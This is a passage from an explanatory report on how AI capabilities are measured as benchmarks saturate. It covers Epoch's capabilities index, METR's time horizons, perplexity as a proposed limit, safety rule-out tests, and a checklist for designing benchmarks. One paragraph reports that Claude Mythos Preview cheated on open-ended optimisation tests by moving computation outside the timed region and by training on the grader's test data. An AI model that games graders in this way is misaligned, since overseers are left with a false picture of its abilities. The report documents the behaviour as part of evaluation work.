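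The speed-up in early 2026 may be due entirely to the change of version. If all 19 of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI corrected or removed were among the private ones, and no model had earned credit for them, only 29 of the original 48 were solvable. GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 would then be 52% of the solvable problems, and o4-mini's three would be 10%. With those scores, the pace before and after January would be almost the same. This is the extreme case. Models may have earned credit for some faulty problems, so the true figures probably lie between the two log-odds columns. The record also rose by only three problems between January and March, when the version did not change.

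The faster pace after June depends on very few answers, because a single problem can change the log-odds substantially near the top of a 41-problem test. Astra failed one problem. If it had failed two, its log-odds would have been 2.97 and the monthly gain would have been 0.33 instead of 0.57, slower than in either earlier period in the corrected column. If it had failed none, its log-odds would have been infinite.

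Log-odds can also distort the rate of progress. In the item response model, they rise linearly with ability only if every item has the same difficulty and discrimination. In the earlier example, where the test's difficulties were spread from 0 to 8, abilities of 3, 5, 7 and 9 give log-odds of −0.5, 0.5, 1.9 and 4.8. Ability rises by two each time, but the log-odds rise by 1.0, then 1.4, then 3.0. Steady progress on a test of mixed difficulty therefore looks like acceleration in log-odds as scores approach the maximum, and Tier 4 scores could have shown the same effect in the summer of 2026.

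### The same two models on different tests

The measured improvement from one model to the next depends on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on three tests of programming agents.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 | 37% | 56% | +19 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 54% | 62% | +8 |
| DeepSWE | 72% | 68% | −4 |

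Artificial Analysis combines these tests in its Coding Agent Index, on which Astra leads Sol 62 to 55. Without Terminal-Bench, the averages would be 65 and 63. On the same company's broader Intelligence Index, the two models performed about equally well, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Depending on which score they cite, someone could describe the step from Sol to Astra as a large advance, a small one or none.

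### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Combining many benchmarks reduces the influence of any one of them, but few models have scores on every benchmark, and the older benchmarks are saturated. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by linking benchmarks through the models they have in common. It uses the curve-fitting method of Ho and colleagues, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark.

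A model tested on two benchmarks links them, which lets the method place other models on the same scale as a benchmark they were never run on. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and model A scores 88% on the old one and 12% on the new one. Those scores correspond to log-odds of about 2 and −2, so A's ability is two units above the old benchmark's difficulty and two below the new one's. Model B, tested only on the new benchmark, scores 50%, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. B is therefore two units above A and should score about 98% on the old benchmark, whose difficulty is four units below B's ability. In practice, the slopes are also unknown, and estimating them requires several shared models.

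The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. The current scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 165 does not mean that a model is 10% more capable than GPT-5.

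In September 2026, two points separated each of the three leading models from the next, a small gap compared with the usual uncertainty in a score. For example, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software rank Astra and Fable 5.1 in opposite orders, a difference that a single score would hide. The pattern is older than these models. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, most generations of Claude have done better on software and worse on mathematics than their general scores would predict, although by May 2026 the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. If the index had leaned more towards mathematics tests, Anthropic's progress would have looked slower and OpenAI's faster.

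### Evidence that progress accelerated in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. The change coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, so the earlier pace is harder to estimate.

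In the fuller analysis from April 2026, Epoch AI tested the acceleration on four measures: the index itself, METR's measure of task length, an index built from mathematics questions, and another built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the data available at some past date, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated. This is a better test than how closely a curve fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can follow past scores and still forecast badly.

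On three of the four measures, a single straight line did worse than curves that allowed progress to speed up. A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. This ratio is larger than the 90% acceleration because it compares two kinds of model, while the 90% figure compares the best models before and after a date. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

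The choice of curve matters more for predicting future progress than for describing past progress. If progress moved from one straight line to a steeper one, the faster pace could continue unchanged, whereas exponential progress would keep accelerating. Scores up to early 2026 were not enough to tell which curve is right.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not concentrated on those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change of pace. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. They are good evidence of acceleration in those subjects but weaker evidence of it in others.

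The estimated trend also depends on which models are included. A company that releases many small updates sets more records than one that waits, even if both improve equally fast. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one that draws a straight line between successive records so that frequent releases do not count as faster progress. The main results held in all four. Including unreleased models can also change the estimate. According to the website Globaia, METR's November 2026 estimate of the benchmark trend at Anthropic was higher than the company's own, mainly because METR included newer models that the public could not use.

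### The objection that capability has no natural units

Calling progress on the capabilities index "twice as fast" makes sense only if a point is the same size everywhere on the index, as a kilometre is everywhere on a road. The step from 130 to 140 equals the step from 150 to 160 only because the method assumes that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve.

Suppose someone halves every distance on the scale above the level the best model had reached in April 2024. The order of the models stays the same. If they also adjust the benchmark curves to match, the curves predict exactly the same scores as before, so no benchmark result could show that the new scale is wrong. But the later pace of 15 points a year becomes 7.5, slightly less than the earlier 8, and the acceleration disappears.

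This scale is implausible because it would bend every benchmark's curve at the same ability level, however hard the benchmark is. Logistic curves are also simpler, which is a reason to prefer them. A gentler stretching of the scale would be harder to rule out, and it could change a 90% acceleration to, say, 50% or 150%. The estimate that progress nearly doubled in speed therefore depends on the choice of curve as well as on the test scores.

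A second problem is that people write new tests in response to current models. After reasoning models arrived, many test builders wanted hard mathematics and programming questions, because models' scores still differed on those. If each generation gains 10 points in mathematics and 2 in everything else, an index that gives mathematics a quarter of the weight rises by 4 points per generation. If the weight of mathematics grows to half, the index rises by 6. That is 50% faster, although the models are improving at the same rate as before. The real method is more complicated than a weighted average, but it also reduces a model's different abilities to one number, which depends partly on the available tests.

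Ho and colleagues found in simulations that their method could reliably detect a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. This does not answer either objection, because they generated the simulated scores themselves, with a single change of pace. The simulations show that the method can detect an acceleration on its own scale, but they do not show that the scale is the right one.

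Several uses of the index remain valid despite the objections. Stretching the scale cannot change which of two models is ahead or how many months one group of models takes to reach a level that another reached earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists one estimate of such a lag, with Chinese models trailing the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Changing the mix of tests can still alter both the ranking and the lag, as the order of Astra and Fable 5.1 on mathematics and software shows. The effect is limited, however, because benchmark scores correlate well even across subjects, as Epoch AI has also found.

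The scale is also useful for forecasting, even if its units have no deeper meaning, because progress on it has followed a straight line and later results can show whether a forecast was right. Epoch AI published its estimate of 15 points a year in December 2025. Starting from Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154 in November 2025, this pace gives 166 for September 2026, which is exactly Astra's score. The older pace of 8 points a year gives about 160. The exact match is partly luck, since individual scores are uncertain by several points, but the faster trend was clearly the better guide.

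Progress on METR's task-length measure also accelerated, but six months later than on the index and by only 40%. Both measures rely heavily on software tasks, so they could share a bias. Their agreement makes it less likely that the acceleration came from a quirk in one set of tests, but it does not establish that general ability improved at nearly double the old rate.

### The length of task a model can complete

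METR's time horizon has a natural unit because it measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a logistic curve to the results, treating tasks that take people longer as more difficult. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

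Even with a natural unit, whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used. METR (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If a horizon grows from one hour to two, then four, then eight, at seven-month intervals, it gains one hour, then two, then four. Progress is therefore accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the horizon, so its finding of a 40% acceleration means that the doublings came faster. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

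Measuring the time horizon in hours is more useful for deciding how much work to hand over at once. Counting doublings is better for extending a trend, because the logarithm of the horizon has risen nearly linearly.

METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does that work every day. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the times for long tasks were too long, recent growth would look faster than it was. This is a real possibility, because in January 2026 METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

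The time horizon can also saturate. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models fail too few of these tasks, so the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of results, much as Astra's log-odds on Tier 4 depend on one problem.

### Perplexity, or how well a model predicts text

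Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that needs no test questions. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well they do this on text that they have not seen. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its average loss over N tokens is

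L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens. Lower is better.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. Perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so these must be values of the loss or something similar. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure and to stay within them until they better understand their models' behaviour. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI with him, later called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

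The loss shows a very different history from the capabilities index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years separate them. The loss is then much lower for GPT-6.2 than for GPT-5.2. On this measure, progress nearly stopped while the capabilities index accelerated, and resumed in 2026.

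Part of the flat stretch could be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If a new method divides the same passage into 90 tokens instead of 100, a model that predicts the passage equally well will have an 11% higher loss per token, which could hide a real improvement. OpenAI also used only a small amount of unseen text. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the shape of the graph, and attributes most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025 to training after pretraining.

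In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, but his main objection to basing limits on it is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, gives his examples, which use Anthropic's internal capability score. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. The two measures therefore rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders, and a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the lower-scoring model, first.

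Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily avoid a limit by changing its training so that the loss gets worse but the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve with the article. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) explains that only the curve's shape can be compared with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Loss can still show whether one company's pretraining is improving faster than before, if the company keeps its test data and method the same.

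Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up well as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Kaplan would keep loss but add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Measuring overall ability after training still requires tests that the best models have not saturated.

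## Choosing or building a test when existing ones are saturated

Anyone who needs an unsaturated test can no longer rely on text-only questions that experts can answer within hours and a program can grade. In May 2026, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI proposed that test builders drop at least one of these features. They can add images, set longer tasks, accept answers that are hard to grade, or choose tasks at which human experts no longer beat AI. Burnham expects all four options to leave room for progress but to take more time and money.

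### Giving up one of the four features

Adding images is probably the easiest change. Burnham thinks one person can still make a worthwhile visual test in a week, and the answers stay easy to grade. On Epoch AI's furniture test, the best models got about 40% in the spring. In November, visual mistakes were still the main source of errors in Humanity's First Exam. A low score can mislead, because a model that misreads a picture fails even if its reasoning is sound. Giving the model a written description of the same picture would help separate visual errors from reasoning errors. Visual tests can also become saturated. Burnham suggested that ARC-AGI is a visual test, and GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI's third version.

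Longer tasks show whether a model can stay on track through a large project. MirrorCode's builders can raise the difficulty by choosing a bigger program for the model to rebuild. The largest, including Apple's programming language Pkl, have roughly 100,000 lines of code. In trials that Epoch AI described before the benchmark's release, the best models made substantial progress on the hardest programs but did not finish them, even with up to about a billion tokens. Tom Adamczewski guessed that they would succeed with more tokens, so a failure may show only that the model had too few. A success can overstate how well a model would do on most software projects, because MirrorCode specifies exactly what the program must do and most projects don't.

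A test can include ordinary professional work if it doesn't have to be easy to grade. The Remote Labor Index uses real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, and human graders judge whether a client who accepted the original work would also accept the AI's version. Burnham reports that models are still far from saturating it. One model, asked to draw the Superman logo, submitted an unrecognisable blob. GDPval, OpenAI's set of office tasks, also uses human graders but is close to saturated. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after its release, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Burnham's explanation is that each GDPval task comes with the documents it needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is and who has the information.

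A smaller version of this approach is to have people judge AI on tasks from their own jobs. In February, a writer at Epoch AI tried to get AI to do three of his, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. Claude Code built a working website for an economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still needed rewriting after about 40 comments. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into a publishing tool and invented the footnotes. The newer models in Hong's trial did not meet the organisation's standard either. Such trials are realistic, but another judge might have accepted the work, and a more skilled user might get better results. Burnham suggests using existing systems of judgement, such as peer review and writing contests, as Google DeepMind did with the Olympiad's official graders.

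The remaining option is to set tasks without treating human performance as the maximum. FrontierMath: Open Problems does this with unsolved mathematics. Optimisation tasks do it with problems that always allow a better answer, such as making a program faster. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on a chip. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours. Anthropic reports these best results in its standard harness:

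| Model | Best speed-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399 times |

The test still has room for higher scores, but the best result depends heavily on luck and on the harness. Opus 4.6 did worse on it than its predecessor, but reached 427× in an experimental harness. Models can also raise an open-ended score by cheating. In a related test of training speed, Mythos Preview moved the calculation outside the part of the program that the grader timed. In a forecasting test, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the affected runs and had people check the top-scoring ones, which makes this kind of test more work to run.

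### Low scores as evidence of safety

Developers have used low scores to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the ability requires certain simpler skills, a model that fails a good test of those skills cannot have it. Developers call this a rule-out test. Once models pass, the test can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, but it doesn't show that they have it either, because a model can have all the simpler skills and still lack the dangerous ability.

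When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that the model had saturated most of the automated tests for whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic's safety policy called for extra precautions once a model could do this, because Anthropic worried that such a model could speed up AI development until the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk no longer worked. Instead of those tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and a better harness.

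Eleven of the 16 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five, several of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. It concluded that they had meant a different threshold or were more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It also called the case that the model did not meet the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and prepared a sabotage risk report as a precaution.

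METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the survey inadequate for this purpose. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. The survey's title and wording also suggested that it was meant to rule the ability out. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, and one of the five never directly answered the question. Rechecking only those answers creates the same kind of bias as auditing only the questions a model got wrong, because nobody looks for mistakes in the other direction.

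METR also objected that a model could greatly speed up research without completely replacing anyone, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. It still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. Its reasons included its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use helps a review, but a company cannot have it when it decides whether to release a model.

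Saturated tests caused a similar problem in computer security. Many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Claude Mythos Preview were nearly saturated. According to Epoch AI, they hid how much better Mythos Preview was at turning software flaws into working attacks, and newer tests revealed the gap.

### What Anthropic has used since

For Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness. Anthropic did not follow up on their answers this time. It concluded that the model was below the threshold mainly because of its experience using the model every day, and acknowledged that outsiders would find this judgement hard to check. It published examples of the model's failures, including a tutorial in which a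 user kept finding factual errors after asking the model to check it.

Anthropic also began tracking progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it split the trend. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, so combining them into an index did not solve the shortage of difficult tests. Anthropic attributed the improvement to human research, based partly on interviews with the people involved.

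By June, METR had the same difficulty with its own tests. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged from the wider evidence that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview. It also ran a few tests of its own, including one that required open-ended research and a written report.

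The most thorough replacement for saturated benchmarks so far is an outside investigation with access to company data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes one in which a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal results, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The pace estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The estimate therefore still depends on benchmarks and on the choice of scale.

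Readers also have to take much of this evidence on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, which did not always match Anthropic's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

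METR (2026) thought in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes Anthropic's decision that the model did not cross the company's threshold for automated research. He describes Anthropic's risk decisions generally as "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well. For the biology tests, he wants Anthropic to explain what higher result would have crossed the threshold. Without a figure set in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether any result would have changed the decision.

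### Whether benchmarks are running out

The pessimistic argument is that tests capable of setting an upper limit are becoming too expensive and slow to build. Suppose a new test has 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours, and two people attempt each one to establish a human baseline. That takes 3,200 hours, or nearly $1 million at $300 an hour, before the cost of writing the tasks. Models may saturate the test before it is finished. Controlled experiments on how much AI helps people also take months, and surveys and outside investigations have the weaknesses already described. In addition, no amount of spending would make an accurate test of a dangerous model give a reassuring result.

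On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham and Adamczewski answered the argument about cost. They expect good tests to become more valuable as they become more expensive, because knowing what models can do matters more as the models become more powerful. They think a test would be extremely valuable if it were the only one not saturated. Burnham suggests comparing the cost of benchmarks with AI companies' revenue. He also notes that test builders have had to find harder tasks before, first after GPT-4 and again after the first reasoning models.

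Adamczewski guesses that AI doubles his own pace when building tests, though he warns that people are bad at estimating this. More staff can also write tasks in parallel, but neither removes every delay. For example, if half of an eight-month project is technical work and AI doubles its speed, the project still takes six months. Adamczewski and Burnham both find that models are poor at choosing good tasks, and Burnham personally reviews every problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems.

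Burnham recommends trying a few hard tasks on current models before building the rest, so that a team can drop a bad idea early. He also argues that a test is useful even if models saturate it on release, because the result shows that they can do those tasks.

This reply is convincing for anyone who wants to know what models can do. It is weaker for safety decisions, because a test that is saturated on release puts no upper limit on a model's ability. METR's experience with Mythos 5 supports the pessimists on this narrower point. Models still fail many tasks, but a failure is reassuring only if the dangerous ability depends on that task. For example, a model that cannot draw a logo might still speed up AI research.

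### A design checklist

1. State the claim that the score will support. GDPval can support a claim about self-contained office tasks, but not one about whole jobs. For a safety test, also publish the score that would trigger precautions before running the model.

2. Spread the difficulty. Include tasks that current models sometimes solve and others well beyond them, with no large gaps between. Don't keep only the questions that today's models fail, because that concentrates errors in the answer key.

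3. Use enough items for the differences that matter. Separating a model that scores 90% from one that scores 94% by two standard errors takes about 370 questions, or fewer if the comparison uses their answers to each question.

4. Audit the answer key and the grader. Have two experts solve a random sample after any filtering, and read the best-scoring attempts for signs of cheating. Anthropic found that its grading of Cybench, a computer-security test, had marked some successful solutions as failures.

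5. Fix and publish the budget, tools and number of attempts, then check that the harness applies them. A bug in Anthropic's tests had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context even when they could use a million.

6. Report the uncertainty along with the score. Publish results for each item where secrecy allows, and average repeated runs instead of choosing the best one.

7. Set rules for revision and retirement before the first results. Give each version a number, rerun every model on questions whose wording has changed, and compare versions on the unchanged questions. When updating the questions, as Akhtar and colleagues recommend, make the new ones harder or more numerous. A general benchmark can stay in use while it still separates the models that people want to compare. A rule-out test needs replacing earlier, before the first model passes it.
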